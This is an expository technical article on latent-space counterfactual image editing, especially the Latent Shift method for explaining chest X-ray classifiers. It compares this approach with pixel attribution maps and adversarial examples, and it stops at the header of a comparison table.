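# Latent-space counterfactual editing of images to explain a classifier's prediction

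## Classifiers, attribution maps, counterfactual images and autoencoders

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a score for each of a set of labels. For a chest X-ray, it might return 0.9 for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) without indicating what in the picture produced that score. Latent-space counterfactual editing helps show this by altering the X-ray until the score falls and displaying the result beside the original. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) did this for a cardiomegaly classifier. With a suitably built editor, the heart's size appeared to follow the score, shrinking as the score fell.

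That was a judgement by eye, but Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) had already measured the effect with a different editing system in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*. They used a segmentation network to outline the heart in each original X-ray, then transferred the outline to the edited versions by aligning the images. Average heart size rose with the target score. Hearts grew in healthy X-rays edited to score above 0.9 and shrank in diseased ones edited to score below 0.1, both with p-values far below 0.001. The edited "diseased" hearts still differed in size from real diseased hearts (p below 0.01).

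If the heart shrinks in the counterfactual image, a radiologist can see that the score depends on heart size, as it should. If a hospital's text marker in the corner of the film fades instead, the classifier may be relying on a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a class label that holds in the training data but is not a sound reason for the prediction.

### The classifier's output and its gradient

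A classifier f takes an image x and returns a score f(x) between 0 and 1. A greyscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, the input size in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, is a list of 50,176 brightness values. A cut-off, often 0.5, converts the score into a yes or a no.

The gradient of f at x is another list of 50,176 numbers. Its i-th entry, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the score changes when pixel i alone gets slightly brighter. If the entry is +0.002, one extra unit of brightness at that pixel raises the score by about 0.002; if it is negative, the score drops. For a small change δ to the whole image,

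f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

A neural network is a chain of differentiable operations, so software can compute every entry of its derivative in one backward pass, called backpropagation. Training uses backpropagation to work out how to adjust the network's weights. To explain a prediction, the weights stay fixed and the derivative is taken with respect to the pixels. The linear approximation this derivative gives holds only near the image x, which limits every method that relies on it.

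### Four attribution maps

The usual way to explain a prediction is an attribution map, or saliency map. This is a heat map that scores each pixel of the original image by its influence on the prediction. Four methods recur in the literature on Cohen and colleagues' Latent Shift method.

Input gradients are the simplest attribution maps. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced them in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). The map is the gradient, usually with the signs removed, so that a pixel is bright if a small change to it would strongly raise or lower the score.

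Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues proposed in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), sets the backward signal to zero at each hidden unit where the gradient is negative or the unit was inactive in the forward pass. A pixel therefore stands out only if some path of active units with positive derivatives connects it to the output, as *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) finds that, on one network, guided backpropagation gives a slightly sharper picture with fewer highlighted pixels than the plain gradient.

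Integrated gradients address the weakness that a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of x. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), choose a neutral baseline image x′, often all zeros, and add up the gradients along the straight line from x′ to x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores of all pixels then sum to f(x) − f(x′), as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes. Under this formula, a pixel that equals the baseline scores zero, whatever its role in the prediction. In the X-ray software of Cohen and colleagues, brightness runs from −1024 to 1024, so an all-zero baseline is mid-grey, and mid-grey tissue is common on a chest film.

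Grad-CAM highlights the patches of an image that matter for one class. It carries the gradient for that class back only as far as the network's final convolutional layer, where each unit summarises a patch of the image. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) notes that the method takes a single backward pass and marks the important regions only coarsely.

### Where, and what change

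All four methods show where in the image the score is sensitive, but not what would have to be different there to change it. A bright patch over the heart could mean that the classifier responds to the heart's size, its density, or a pacemaker lying in front of it. Signed gradients help little, because "brighter here, darker there" across thousands of pixels rarely forms anything a person can name. Sundararajan and colleagues write that their method does not address how input features interact or what logic the network uses.

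In *Using StyleGAN for Visual Interpretability of Deep Learning Models on Medical Images*, Schutte, Moindrot and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of explanation for a classifier that graded knee osteoarthritis on X-rays. On one knee, Grad-CAM highlighted the outer side of the joint. Their series of edited images, with predicted severity increasing at each step, showed the gap between the bones narrowing and bony spurs growing at the edges, the signs doctors use to recognise the disease. They also had real X-rays of the same patient from 12, 24 and 72 months later, and they judged the synthetic progression biologically plausible. The comparison is visual and covers only one patient, so it illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

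The contrast was sharper for a second classifier, which detected tumour cells in images of lymph-node tissue. The evidence was spread across the whole image, so Grad-CAM had no particular region to pick out. The edited images showed tumour cells appearing and lymphocytes, a kind of immune cell, disappearing as the tumour score rose. Singla and colleagues describe the same problem with X-rays, where a heat map highlights nearly everything when a disease affects large parts of the image.

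Subtracting an edited image from the original also gives a map of where the image changed, but a heat map cannot be converted into an edited image.

### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

The idea of explaining a decision by describing what would have reversed it is older than image editing. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, brought it into the debate on automated decisions and European data protection law. In their standard example, a bank refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, but would have agreed at £45,000. The applicant learns something useful without understanding the model. In general form, the score was p because certain variables had certain values, and it would have been p′ if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. The best counterfactual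 changes as little as possible, which Wachter and colleagues call the "closest possible world", a phrase from the philosophy of counterfactuals.

Two cautions in their paper also apply to edited images. First, a counterfactual describes what the model's output depends on, which may not match how the world works. The shrinking heart is a fact about the classifier, not evidence about treatment. Second, each counterfactual shows only some of the dependencies. If a counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision about that person depended on race, but the decision may also have depended on race when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. Similarly, an edited X-ray in which the ribs are unchanged does not show that the ribs were irrelevant.

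The altered case should also be one that could exist. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades, then searched for the nearest inputs that would give an average prediction. With a naive measure of distance, and with race restricted to its permitted values, the search returned a grade-point average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. Rescaling each variable by its spread brought the grades back into range.

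The smallest change that flips an image classifier's prediction is usually almost imperceptible, and the resulting image is called an adversarial example. Wachter and colleagues point out that an adversarial example is technically a counterfactual. It is useless as an explanation, though, because a person comparing the two images sees no difference. Their informal account is that such images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and they concluded in 2017 that counterfactuals could not yet reliably serve as explanations for this kind of data.

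The set of plausible images is called the data manifold. A random grid of 50,176 brightness values is almost never a chest X-ray. The grids that are X-rays form a thin, curved sheet inside the space of all possible grids. Some changes, such as a slightly larger heart or a slightly tilted patient, move an image along the sheet, while others move it off. *xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a two-dimensional example in which the data points lie on a parabola and a straight line separates two classes. An adversarial search takes whatever route towards the line lowers the classifier's confidence fastest, so it can end far from the parabola, at a point that resembles no data. A search restricted to the parabola crosses the line at a point that could have been a real observation.

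### The autoencoder as a stand-in for the manifold

The sheet on which chest X-rays lie has no known equation, but an autoencoder can learn an approximation to it. An autoencoder has an encoder E, which compresses an image x into a shorter list of numbers z = E(x), the latent representation, and a decoder D, which expands z back into an image. Training adjusts both to make the reconstruction D(E(x)) resemble x as closely as possible, and it needs no labels. Because the decoder was trained only to produce X-rays, small changes to z tend to change the image in ways that an X-ray could show.

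The length of z is the bottleneck. Cohen and colleagues chose 4,608 numbers, about a tenth of the pixel count. In their cardiomegaly example, a large bottleneck gave spotty changes around the heart that did not clearly alter its size. Smaller ones made the heart grow and shrink, but below a certain size the autoencoder lost fine structures such as the ribs, and an edit can only show features that the decoder can reproduce.

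*Latent-CF* (Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues, 2020) compared two gradient-descent searches for counterfactuals, one on the pixels and one on an autoencoder's latent representation z, using a classifier that separates handwritten fours from nines. The pixel search altered 96.9% of the pixels, mostly by tiny amounts, while the latent search altered 29.7%, concentrated around the digit. Another pixel-based method, which adds several penalty terms to keep the result realistic, altered only 15.5% but took 7.3 seconds, compared with 1.4 for the latent search. Digits are far simpler than X-rays, so these results are limited evidence of how well an autoencoder handles medical detail.

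### From xGEMs to Latent Shift

These methods differ mainly in which model generates the edited image and how they choose where to move in its latent space. In the first, xGEMs (June 2018), Joshi and colleagues step through the latent space of a generative model until the classifier's label changes. The model can be a variational autoencoder, which resembles a plain autoencoder but also regularises the latent space, or a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images while a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. GANs give sharper images than variational autoencoders, which tend to blur. Singla and colleagues found this blurring when they ran xGEMs on faces and chest X-rays.

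Progressive Exaggeration, which Singla and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020, uses a GAN that takes the desired score as input and generates a matching image. Earlier that year, in February, *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, by Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, combined an adversarial autoencoder with a decision tree to morph an image from one class into another.

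Schutte and colleagues applied StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic faces, to medical images in a workshop paper in late 2020. They generate synthetic images, record the classifier's prediction for each, and fit a linear model that estimates this prediction from the latent representation. The linear model's coefficients give the direction of the edit, so the method doesn't use the classifier's gradient. Three radiologists who tried to tell synthetic knee images from real ones were right 58% of the time, close to chance. The linear model was less accurate than the knee classifier, with an AUC (a measure of ranking accuracy on which 50% is chance) of 80% against 89%, so the explanation may miss some of what the classifier relied on.

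Latent-CF followed in December 2020 and used the simplest components so far, an ordinary autoencoder and gradient descent. Cohen and colleagues introduced Latent Shift in 2021 to address two practical problems with earlier systems. First, GANs are slow and difficult to train, because their loss functions are unstable and small changes to the settings can make training fail. Second, the generating and classifying parts had to be trained together, so these systems could not be used with existing classifiers.

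Both complaints are only partly true of the earlier work. xGEMs can use a variational autoencoder, and both xGEMs and the StyleGAN method train their image generator separately from the classifier. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this separation. Even Progressive Exaggeration can explain an existing classifier, which it treats as a fixed black box, but its generator's training objective includes that classifier's output, so each new classifier requires training a new GAN. Neither complaint applies to Latent-CF, which Cohen and colleagues do not discuss.

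Latent Shift simplifies the approach further by computing the gradient only once and moving the latent representation in both directions along it, whereas xGEMs and Latent-CF recompute the gradient repeatedly while searching for a counterfactual. A hospital or laboratory that already has a differentiable chest X-ray classifier can apply Latent Shift without changing the classifier, and can use one autoencoder to compare several classifiers on the same image.

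## How the latent gradient step edits an image

Latent Shift needs a differentiable classifier f and a differentiable autoencoder that accept the same kind of image. In the method's Python package, also called *Latent Shift*, a user loads a face classifier and an autoencoder separately, passes both to the explanation routine and picks the label to explain.

### From one image to a video

The X-ray x first passes through the autoencoder, which gives z = E(x) and the reconstruction D(z). The classifier then scores the reconstruction, not the original X-ray. Backpropagation runs from that score back through the classifier and the decoder and stops at z. The result is a gradient with one entry for each latent number instead of one for each pixel. Cohen and colleagues add a multiple of this gradient to z and decode the sum:

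z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

x′_λ = D(z_λ)

The multiplier λ sets the size of the shift. A positive λ strengthens the evidence for the prediction, a negative λ weakens it, and λ = 0 returns the reconstruction.

Because the gradient stays fixed, each further frame requires only one pass through the decoder, and one through the classifier to obtain its score. Decoding z_λ for values of λ from the most negative to slightly positive gives a sequence of X-rays that can be played as a short GIF, hence the title *Gifsplanation*.

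The later papers put a minus sign in the formula. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) subtracts λ times the gradient, so a positive λ lowers the score. *Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2025) also describes a subtraction, but its search lowers λ to lower the score, which fits the 2021 sign. The method is the same in all three papers, but anyone comparing their plots or code has to check the sign first.

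The method needed one substantial change for CT scans, because backpropagation through a whole volume takes too much memory. The 2025 version encodes and decodes the scan slice by slice, stacks the decoded slices into a volume for the classifier, and lets the gradient flow back to only a small group of slices, typically up to about ten on a graphics card with 32 GB of memory. The classifier still receives the full scan, but each edit can alter only the slices in its group. Editing one group takes 30 seconds, so a scan of 100 slices takes five minutes. Cohen and colleagues keep the edits separate because joining them into one volume introduces inconsistencies between groups.

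### How far to shift

If the shift is too small, the score hardly moves and the frames look alike. If it is too large, the picture distorts and stops representing the disease. Cohen and colleagues therefore use the score to set the size of the shift. In the main text of the 2021 paper, a search picks the two ends of the sequence so that the score falls by 30% at one end and rises by 5% at the other. It is unclear whether these are percentage points or shares of the starting score. The pseudocode in the appendix follows a different rule, so anyone reproducing the paper has to choose between the two. It lowers λ in steps of 10 until the score starts to rise, the score has dropped by more than 0.5, or λ reaches −1,000.

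The conference poster by Cohen and colleagues shows only the downward half of the sequence, from −30% to 0%. This fits a remark in the paper, based on judgement by eye, that diseases seemed clearest when the sequence removed them, whereas earlier work had exaggerated them. A plausible reason is that a positive prediction has more room to fall than to rise, since a score of 0.9 can fall by 0.9 but rise by only 0.1.

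In their 2023 work on face classifiers, Cohen and colleagues stopped the search once the score had fallen by 0.6 or started to rise. A fall of 0.6 takes any score to 0.4 or below, past the 0.5 cut-off, and they had found that just crossing 0.5 did not always change the image enough. A weak positive prediction of 0.55 cannot fall that far, so its search can end only when the score starts to rise. The CT version also searches until the score stops falling, but it stops early if the total change in pixel values exceeds 5%, which typically indicates a failed edit.

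The score can turn upward because the gradient gives the slope only at z. Cohen and colleagues saw the limit in a test on lung size. They took a network that marks lung pixels in a CT scan, summed its output, and used Latent Shift to lower the total. The lungs in the edited scan shrank visibly, but beyond a certain shift the total stopped falling. Moving further in the chosen latent direction may not have been able to remove more lung, but they thought it more likely that the autoencoder could not represent smaller lungs.

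Values of λ do not carry over from one autoencoder to another. Cohen and colleagues noticed in 2021 that the useful range depended on the decoder, which follows from the formula. Suppose someone rebuilds a decoder so that latent numbers half as large produce the same images. Changing a latent number by a given amount now has twice the effect on the image, so the gradient doubles too, and the same λ changes the image four times as much.

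The useful range of λ also depends on how confident the prediction is. Many classifiers produce their final score with a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1 and flattens near both ends. Its slope is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. This shrinks the gradient without changing its direction, so a score of 0.99 needs a λ about 25 times larger than a score of 0.5 for the same latent movement. Using one λ for every image would therefore make the weakest edits to images with the most confident predictions.

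Cohen and colleagues also plotted the score against λ for three chest X-ray classifiers, using the same image and autoencoder. The curves differed because each classifier has its own gradient, which sets the direction of movement through the latent space. They took the smoothness of the curves as a sign of a good latent representation.

### Reducing the frames to one map

Cohen and colleagues needed a single still image to compare the method with attribution maps. Their preferred recipe, latentshift-max, compares every shifted frame with the reconstruction and keeps the largest difference at each pixel, whether the pixel got brighter or darker. If a pixel has brightness 100 in the reconstruction and 90, 60 and 75 in three shifted frames, its value in the map is 40. Because the frames are compared with the reconstruction, not with the original image, detail that the autoencoder lost does not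 show up as a change.

Cohen and colleagues tried three other ways to compute the map: averaging the frames, subtracting one end of the sequence from the other, and averaging the changes between neighbouring frames. They write that latentshift-max worked best, although in their appendix they find the four maps hard to tell apart.

Such a map marks a ring between the heart's old and new outlines whether the heart shrinks or grows, so it doesn't show the direction of the change. Cohen and colleagues also computed optical flow, which estimates how each part of the picture moves from frame to frame and does show direction.

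### What the decoder does to the pixel gradient

The simplest way to lower a classifier's score is to step against the pixel gradient ∇f, to x + λ·∇f with a negative λ. On a neural network, this usually produces an adversarial example. Latent Shift uses the same classifier and the same kind of derivative, so the difference in its results must come from the decoder.

Let J be the decoder's Jacobian, a table of derivatives. The entry in row i and column k is the rate at which pixel i brightens as latent number k grows. For the X-ray autoencoder the table has 50,176 rows and 4,608 columns. By the chain rule, the latent gradient is

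∂f(D(z))/∂z = Jᵀ · ∇f,

where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged and ∇f is the pixel gradient at the reconstruction. For a small shift, the decoder turns a latent movement into an image change by multiplying it by J. Putting the two together gives

x′_λ ≈ D(z) + λ · J · Jᵀ · ∇f.

Latent Shift differs from a plain pixel step because it starts from the reconstruction and multiplies the pixel gradient by J·Jᵀ, where J is the decoder's Jacobian. The software never has to build that matrix, because backpropagation computes Jᵀ·∇f directly and decoding the shifted latent code approximately applies J.

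The matrix J·Jᵀ filters the pixel gradient. An image of 50,176 pixels can change in 50,176 independent directions, but the matrix can produce changes in at most 4,608 of them. The component of the gradient in the remaining 45,568 or more directions has no effect on the edit. Much adversarial noise lies in these directions because it consists of tiny, unrelated changes in neighbouring pixels, which a decoder trained on X-rays can barely produce.

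The filter also weights the directions it lets through. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) derives the same expression for gradient steps in the latent space of any generative model. It analyses the expression with a singular value decomposition, which splits J into perpendicular patterns of pixels. Each pattern has a strength σ, the amount it changes in the image per unit of latent movement. J·Jᵀ multiplies the part of the pixel gradient along each pattern by σ². Suppose that in some decoder heart size has a strength of 10 and a thin line at the edge of the lung has a strength of 0.1, which gives factors of 100 and 0.01. If the classifier is equally sensitive to both, the edit changes heart size 10,000 times as much as the line.

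The same approximation gives the change in the score:

f(x′_λ) ≈ f(D(z)) + λ · |Jᵀ · ∇f|².

The squared length of the latent gradient cannot be negative, so unless the gradient is zero, a small positive λ raises the score above the reconstruction's score and a small negative λ lowers it. Cohen and colleagues write that with a positive λ the shifted image should score higher than the original x. The formula does not ensure that, and in their tests reconstructions often scored lower than the X-rays they came from.

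### An example in which the main evidence disappears

A tiny invented example, which comes from none of these papers, shows what the filter can hide. Take an image of three pixels and a classifier with the raw score

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + 5·x₃.

The decoder has two latent numbers and cannot light up the last pixel at all:

D(z) = (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂, 0).

For the image x = (1, 1, 1), the encoder returns z = (1, 0), and the reconstruction is (1, 1, 0). The original scores 7 and the reconstruction scores 2, so reconstruction lowers the score by 5 before any latent shift.

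The pixel gradient is (1, 1, 5), with its largest entry at x₃. Multiplying it by Jᵀ gives the latent gradient (2, 0). With λ = −0.5, z moves from (1, 0) to (0, 0), which decodes to the image (0, 0, 0). The video would show two pixels fading as the score fell smoothly from 2 to 0. Pixel x₃, which was responsible for most of the original score, would be black in every frame, so the video would omit its contribution while looking like a complete explanation.

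The decoder removes x₃ whether it stands for pixel noise to which the classifier happens to be sensitive or for a faint fracture line. Removing noise is the decoder's purpose, but removing the fracture line removes the main reason for the prediction. The mathematics is the same in both cases. In this example, a careful user could at least recognize a possible problem from the reconstruction gap, 7 − 2 = 5.

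The gap is no safeguard against the weighting by σ², though. Give the decoder a third latent number with a weak effect on the last pixel:

D(z) = (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂, 0.1·z₃).

The encoder can now represent x exactly, as z = (1, 0, 10). The reconstruction equals the original, so both score 7 and the gap is zero. The latent gradient is (2, 0, 0.5). A shift of λ = −0.5 gives z = (0, 0, 9.75), which decodes to (0, 0, 0.975) and scores 4.875. The two least influential pixels have gone from 1 to 0, and the most influential has dimmed by 2.5%. Someone watching the video would again conclude that the first two pixels mattered and the last did not.

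### Two decoders, the same images, different edits

The factor of 0.1 in that last decoder was an arbitrary choice of scale. If the encoder had stored the last pixel as 1 instead of 10, with a matching decoder, the autoencoder would have reproduced the same images, but the edit would have been different. The choice of latent coordinates can even reverse the direction in which a pixel moves, as another invented example shows.

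Let the classifier be f(x) = 3·x₁ + x₂, so that brightening either pixel raises the score. Two decoders are available:

- D_A(z) = (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂)
- D_B(z) = (z₁ + 2·z₂, z₁ − 2·z₂)

Both decoders can produce every two-pixel image, and each allows perfect reconstruction if its encoder scales z₂ to match. With D_A, the latent gradient is (4, 2), and the image changes by (6, 2) per unit of λ. With D_B, the latent gradient is (4, 4), and the image changes by (12, −4) per unit of λ.

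The two edits raise the score by 20 and 32 points per unit of λ. In the edit from D_A, the right-hand pixel brightens along with the left. In the edit from D_B, it darkens, because D_B changes the two pixels in opposite directions more easily than it changes them together. A viewer would naturally but wrongly infer from this second edit that the classifier responds to a dark right-hand pixel. Training an autoencoder to minimise reconstruction error does not favour either decoder.

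A correction from differential geometry is to multiply the latent gradient by the inverse of JᵀJ before moving z. This cancels the effect of the latent coordinates. The image then moves along the part of the pixel gradient that the decoder can produce, with every producible direction weighted equally. The corrected direction is (3, 1) for both D_A and D_B. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) proves that latent gradient descent with this kind of correction matches gradient descent on the data manifold, up to an error that shrinks with the square of the step size. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) starts from the same problem, that distances and directions in latent space do not reflect those on the manifold.

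Latent Shift makes no such correction. With one, the direction in the three-pixel example with the weak third latent number would be (1, 1, 5), so the important pixel would appear at full strength. But the correction would also bring back at full strength anything else the decoder can produce only faintly, including noise. If the decoder is fully invertible, the corrected step is the pixel gradient, and the result is an adversarial example again. A workable correction therefore has to discard the directions with very small σ, and someone has to choose the cut-off. No correction can bring back a feature that the decoder cannot produce at all, as in the original version of the example.

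### One direction or repeated steps

The two older methods closest to Latent Shift recompute the gradient as they go. In xGEMs, Joshi and colleagues look for the latent representation that minimises a sum of two terms:

distance(x, D(z)) + c · loss(f(D(z)), target label).

The distance term keeps the edited image close to the original, and the loss term pushes the classifier towards the other label, with c setting the balance. The search starts at the encoded image, takes a small step, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and continues until the label switches. (The algorithm as printed has a plus sign in the update, but minimising the sum requires a minus.)

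Balasubramanian and colleagues simplify this in Latent-CF by dropping the distance term. Their loss depends only on how far the score f(D(z)) is from a target such as 0.5, and the search stops when the score is close enough. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a method even closer to Latent Shift. It repeats the update z ← z + η·∇f(D(z)), with a small step size η, until the score reaches a chosen value.

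With plain gradient descent, all these searches start along much the same line as Latent Shift. In Latent-CF and the 2025 method, the first step is exactly a multiple of the latent gradient. This also holds for xGEMs with a binary classifier if the encoder has found the best reconstruction, because the distance term then has zero slope at the starting point. The methods' paths differ from the second step onwards.

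How much that matters depends on how the latent gradient changes direction. Suppose, in another invented case, that the raw score depends on two latent numbers as z₁² + 10·z₂², and the image starts at (1, 1) with a score of 11. The gradient there is (2, 20), which points almost entirely along z₂. Along this single line, the score drops to about 0.81 at λ ≈ −0.05 and then rises, so the Latent Shift search would stop there. By then z₂ is close to 0, but z₁ has only gone from 1 to 0.9. Repeated small steps would go on to reduce z₁ as well. If z₁ controlled the size of the heart and z₂ the amount of fluid around the lungs, the Latent Shift video would show the fluid clearing and the heart hardly changing, even though the classifier responds to both.

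Moving in a single direction requires no optimiser settings and makes the video easier to interpret. The latent representations of any two frames differ only by a multiple of the gradient, so the video shows one change at different strengths. A repeated search may change one feature early and a different one later, and where it ends depends on the step size and the stopping rule. However, a search that updates its direction at each step is more likely to reach a target score, whereas Latent Shift can reach the end of its usable range before the prediction changes.

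### When latent steps stay on the data manifold

The argument for working in latent space depends on the decoded images remaining plausible. Dombrowski and colleagues give the most developed theory of when they do. They assume that real images fill a very thin layer of thickness δ around the data manifold, and analyze how J·Jᵀ affects the part of the pixel gradient that points out of this layer.

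The main theorem concerns normalising flows, which are invertible generative networks with as many latent numbers as there are pixels. A flow learns to turn simple random numbers, spread evenly in all directions around zero, into realistic images. If it has learned the data well, nearly all its images must fall inside the thin layer, so it has to compress the wide cloud of latent points in the directions that point out of the layer. Moving one unit in the corresponding latent directions then barely changes the image. As δ shrinks to zero, so does the part of J·Jᵀ perpendicular to the manifold, and gradient steps in latent space move along the manifold instead of leaving it.

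For autoencoders and GANs, Dombrowski and colleagues prove a similar result under stronger assumptions. The decoder's possible outputs must include the whole data manifold and extend beyond it in every perpendicular direction in which the decoder can move an image. The proof follows a path in latent space that crosses the thin layer. As the layer gets thinner, the path's length in latent space stays the same, so each unit of latent movement changes the image less.

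An autoencoder that drops diagnostic detail violates the first of these assumptions. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that an autoencoder loses information unless it is perfectly trained and its bottleneck has the same dimension as the data. That dimension is unknown for chest X-rays, and Cohen and colleagues chose their bottleneck's dimension by looking at the results. The theorems also describe small steps, but Latent Shift takes one step whose length depends on how much the score has to fall.

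The clearest test uses data whose manifold has a known formula. Dombrowski and colleagues placed points along a helix in three-dimensional space, trained a classifier to separate its upper half from its lower half, and trained a flow on the points. Over 1,000 successful searches with each kind of gradient, steps in the original space ended at a median distance of 2.34 from the helix, and steps in the flow's latent space ended at 0.01. This supports the theorem for a well-trained flow on a simple curve, but it is weaker evidence for an autoencoder with a narrow bottleneck.

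No one can measure a photograph's distance to the manifold, so the evidence is indirect. Dombrowski and colleagues edited celebrity portraits until a blond-hair classifier with 94% test accuracy was 99% confident that the person was blond. The training images most similar to the latent-space edits mostly showed blond people, while those most similar to the adversarial examples mostly did not. Simpler classifiers also labeled the latent-space edits as blond, but not the adversarial examples. Distances in pixels could not separate the two groups, but the adversarial examples lay further from the training images in the flow's latent space. This last comparison is less convincing because it relies on the same kind of model that guided the edits.

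In the experiment with handwritten fours and nines, Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated how common each pixel's brightness was among digits of the target class. Latent-CF averaged 0.133, compared with 0.105 for the plain pixel search. But a pixel search with a better distance penalty reached 0.131 without a decoder. Replacing Latent-CF's autoencoder with a variational one also gave 0.133. The measure treats each pixel separately, so an image can score well even if its combination of pixels would never occur in a real digit.

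*Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) argues that the plain latent steps used by Dombrowski and colleagues risk "falling off" the manifold, because nothing stops z from moving into regions where the generative model had no training data and has to extrapolate. The theorems do not rule this out, since they assume a well-trained model and small steps. The 2024 paper instead uses a variational autoencoder that also estimates its own uncertainty. The method treats paths through uncertain regions as longer, so the search avoids those regions unless it has no better route.

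Latent Shift has no such penalty. Only the stopping rules and, in the CT version, the 5% limit on pixel change restrict the edit. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the decoder doesn't guarantee that an edit changes only what the classifier uses. Some features may be impossible to change, and others may be entangled with unrelated ones, so that changing one also changes the other. The researchers rely on the method having worked in practice.

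### Counterfactual images and adversarial examples

Cohen and colleagues (2021) describe their aim as "the exact opposite of an adversarial attack", but several theorists have argued that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are much closer than that. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) call them "formally equivalent". They argue that the difference is semantic and depends on whether the change means something to a person. No formula for finding the smallest change that flips a prediction includes that condition.

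In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) worked out when counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples coincide. They compared the counterfactual search of Wachter and colleagues with DeepFool, a standard attack, on a classifier whose score is locally linear, f(x) = w·x + b. Both methods move the input perpendicular to the flat decision boundary, which is the shortest route to it. For example, if w = (3, 4) and the score is 10, each can reach a score of zero by changing the input by (−1.2, −1.6). With suitable settings, the two outputs are identical, and the same holds for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is also well known.

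A defender of Latent Shift could accept this result and reply that the decoder separates the two by keeping the image on the data manifold. Cohen and colleagues wrote more cautiously in 2023 that the two follow similar logic and that the constraint to plausible images is the key distinction. They illustrated this on only one face, using a smiling classifier that they had deliberately made to depend on arched eyebrows as well. A pixel search in the style of Wachter and colleagues covered the face with small swirls, which changed the smiling score but not the score of a separate eyebrow classifier, so the edit failed to expose the dependence.

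Adversarial attacks can also use a decoder, so using one does not by itself distinguish a counterfactual from an adversarial example. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method that searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, with an attack that searches the latent space of a GAN for "natural" adversarial examples. Both look for the smallest latent movement that changes the predicted label. Their objectives are identical if they use the same encoder and decoder and the counterfactual method holds no features fixed.

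Experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues supported the algebra. They trained neural networks on two tabular datasets, one on income and one on criminal defendants, and ranked the features by how much each method changed them. The rank correlations between counterfactual methods and attacks were 0.92 to 1.00 when both worked on the raw features or both used a decoder. When one method used a decoder and the other did not, the correlations were 0.63 to 0.74. This suggests that whether a method uses a decoder affects its output more than whether it was designed as an explanation or an attack. Both datasets had a modest number of columns, so the figures may not apply to images, where the difference between a decoded edit and pixel noise is much easier to see.

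*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) instead treats adversarial examples as a subclass of counterfactual explanations, with different aims and uses, according to Pawelczyk and colleagues' summary. Joshi and colleagues had already noted a practical overlap in 2018. Detecting noise that points off the manifold can protect a classifier against ordinary attacks, and examples found along the manifold reveal the weaknesses that remain.

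That overlap is useful to someone auditing a classifier. Suppose an edit fades only the hospital's text marker and the cardiomegaly score drops sharply. The edit is a successful attack, since the heart is still enlarged and the classifier now misses it. It also reveals a weakness to the auditor, who can see the change because it went through a decoder.

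## Comparisons with pixel attribution maps

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues compared their latentshift-max maps, which record the largest change at each pixel, with input gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. They examined how well each map matched regions experts marked on the X-rays and how strongly it depended on the classifier's weights.

### Overlap with expert regions

The comparison used three published classifiers, all built on DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network. XRV-all was trained on seven chest X-ray datasets and XRV-mimic_ch on one. JF Healthcare developed the third classifier for the CheXpert competition, where it once ranked first.

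Cohen and colleagues took 80 images for each of six findings. Experts had drawn boxes around atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), effusion (fluid around the lung) and masses, and outlines around lung opacity and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The study used intersection over union (IoU), the area where two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions.

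A heat map has no definite boundary, so someone has to decide which pixels count as highlighted. Cohen and colleagues kept the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the expert's region contained. The rule is the same for every method, but it also sets each highlighted area to the correct size in advance, and Cohen and colleagues call the results best-case values.

Because the two regions have the same size, an IoU converts directly into a share of pixels. If a fraction q of the highlighted pixels lies inside the expert's region, then

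IoU = q / (2 − q).

An IoU of 0.33 therefore means that about half of the highlighted pixels lie inside the region. At 0.11, a fifth of them do, and at 0.02, only one in 25. The table shows seven of the 14 combinations of finding and classifier, along with the AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Finding | Classifier | AUC | Input gradients | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Latent Shift |
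|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
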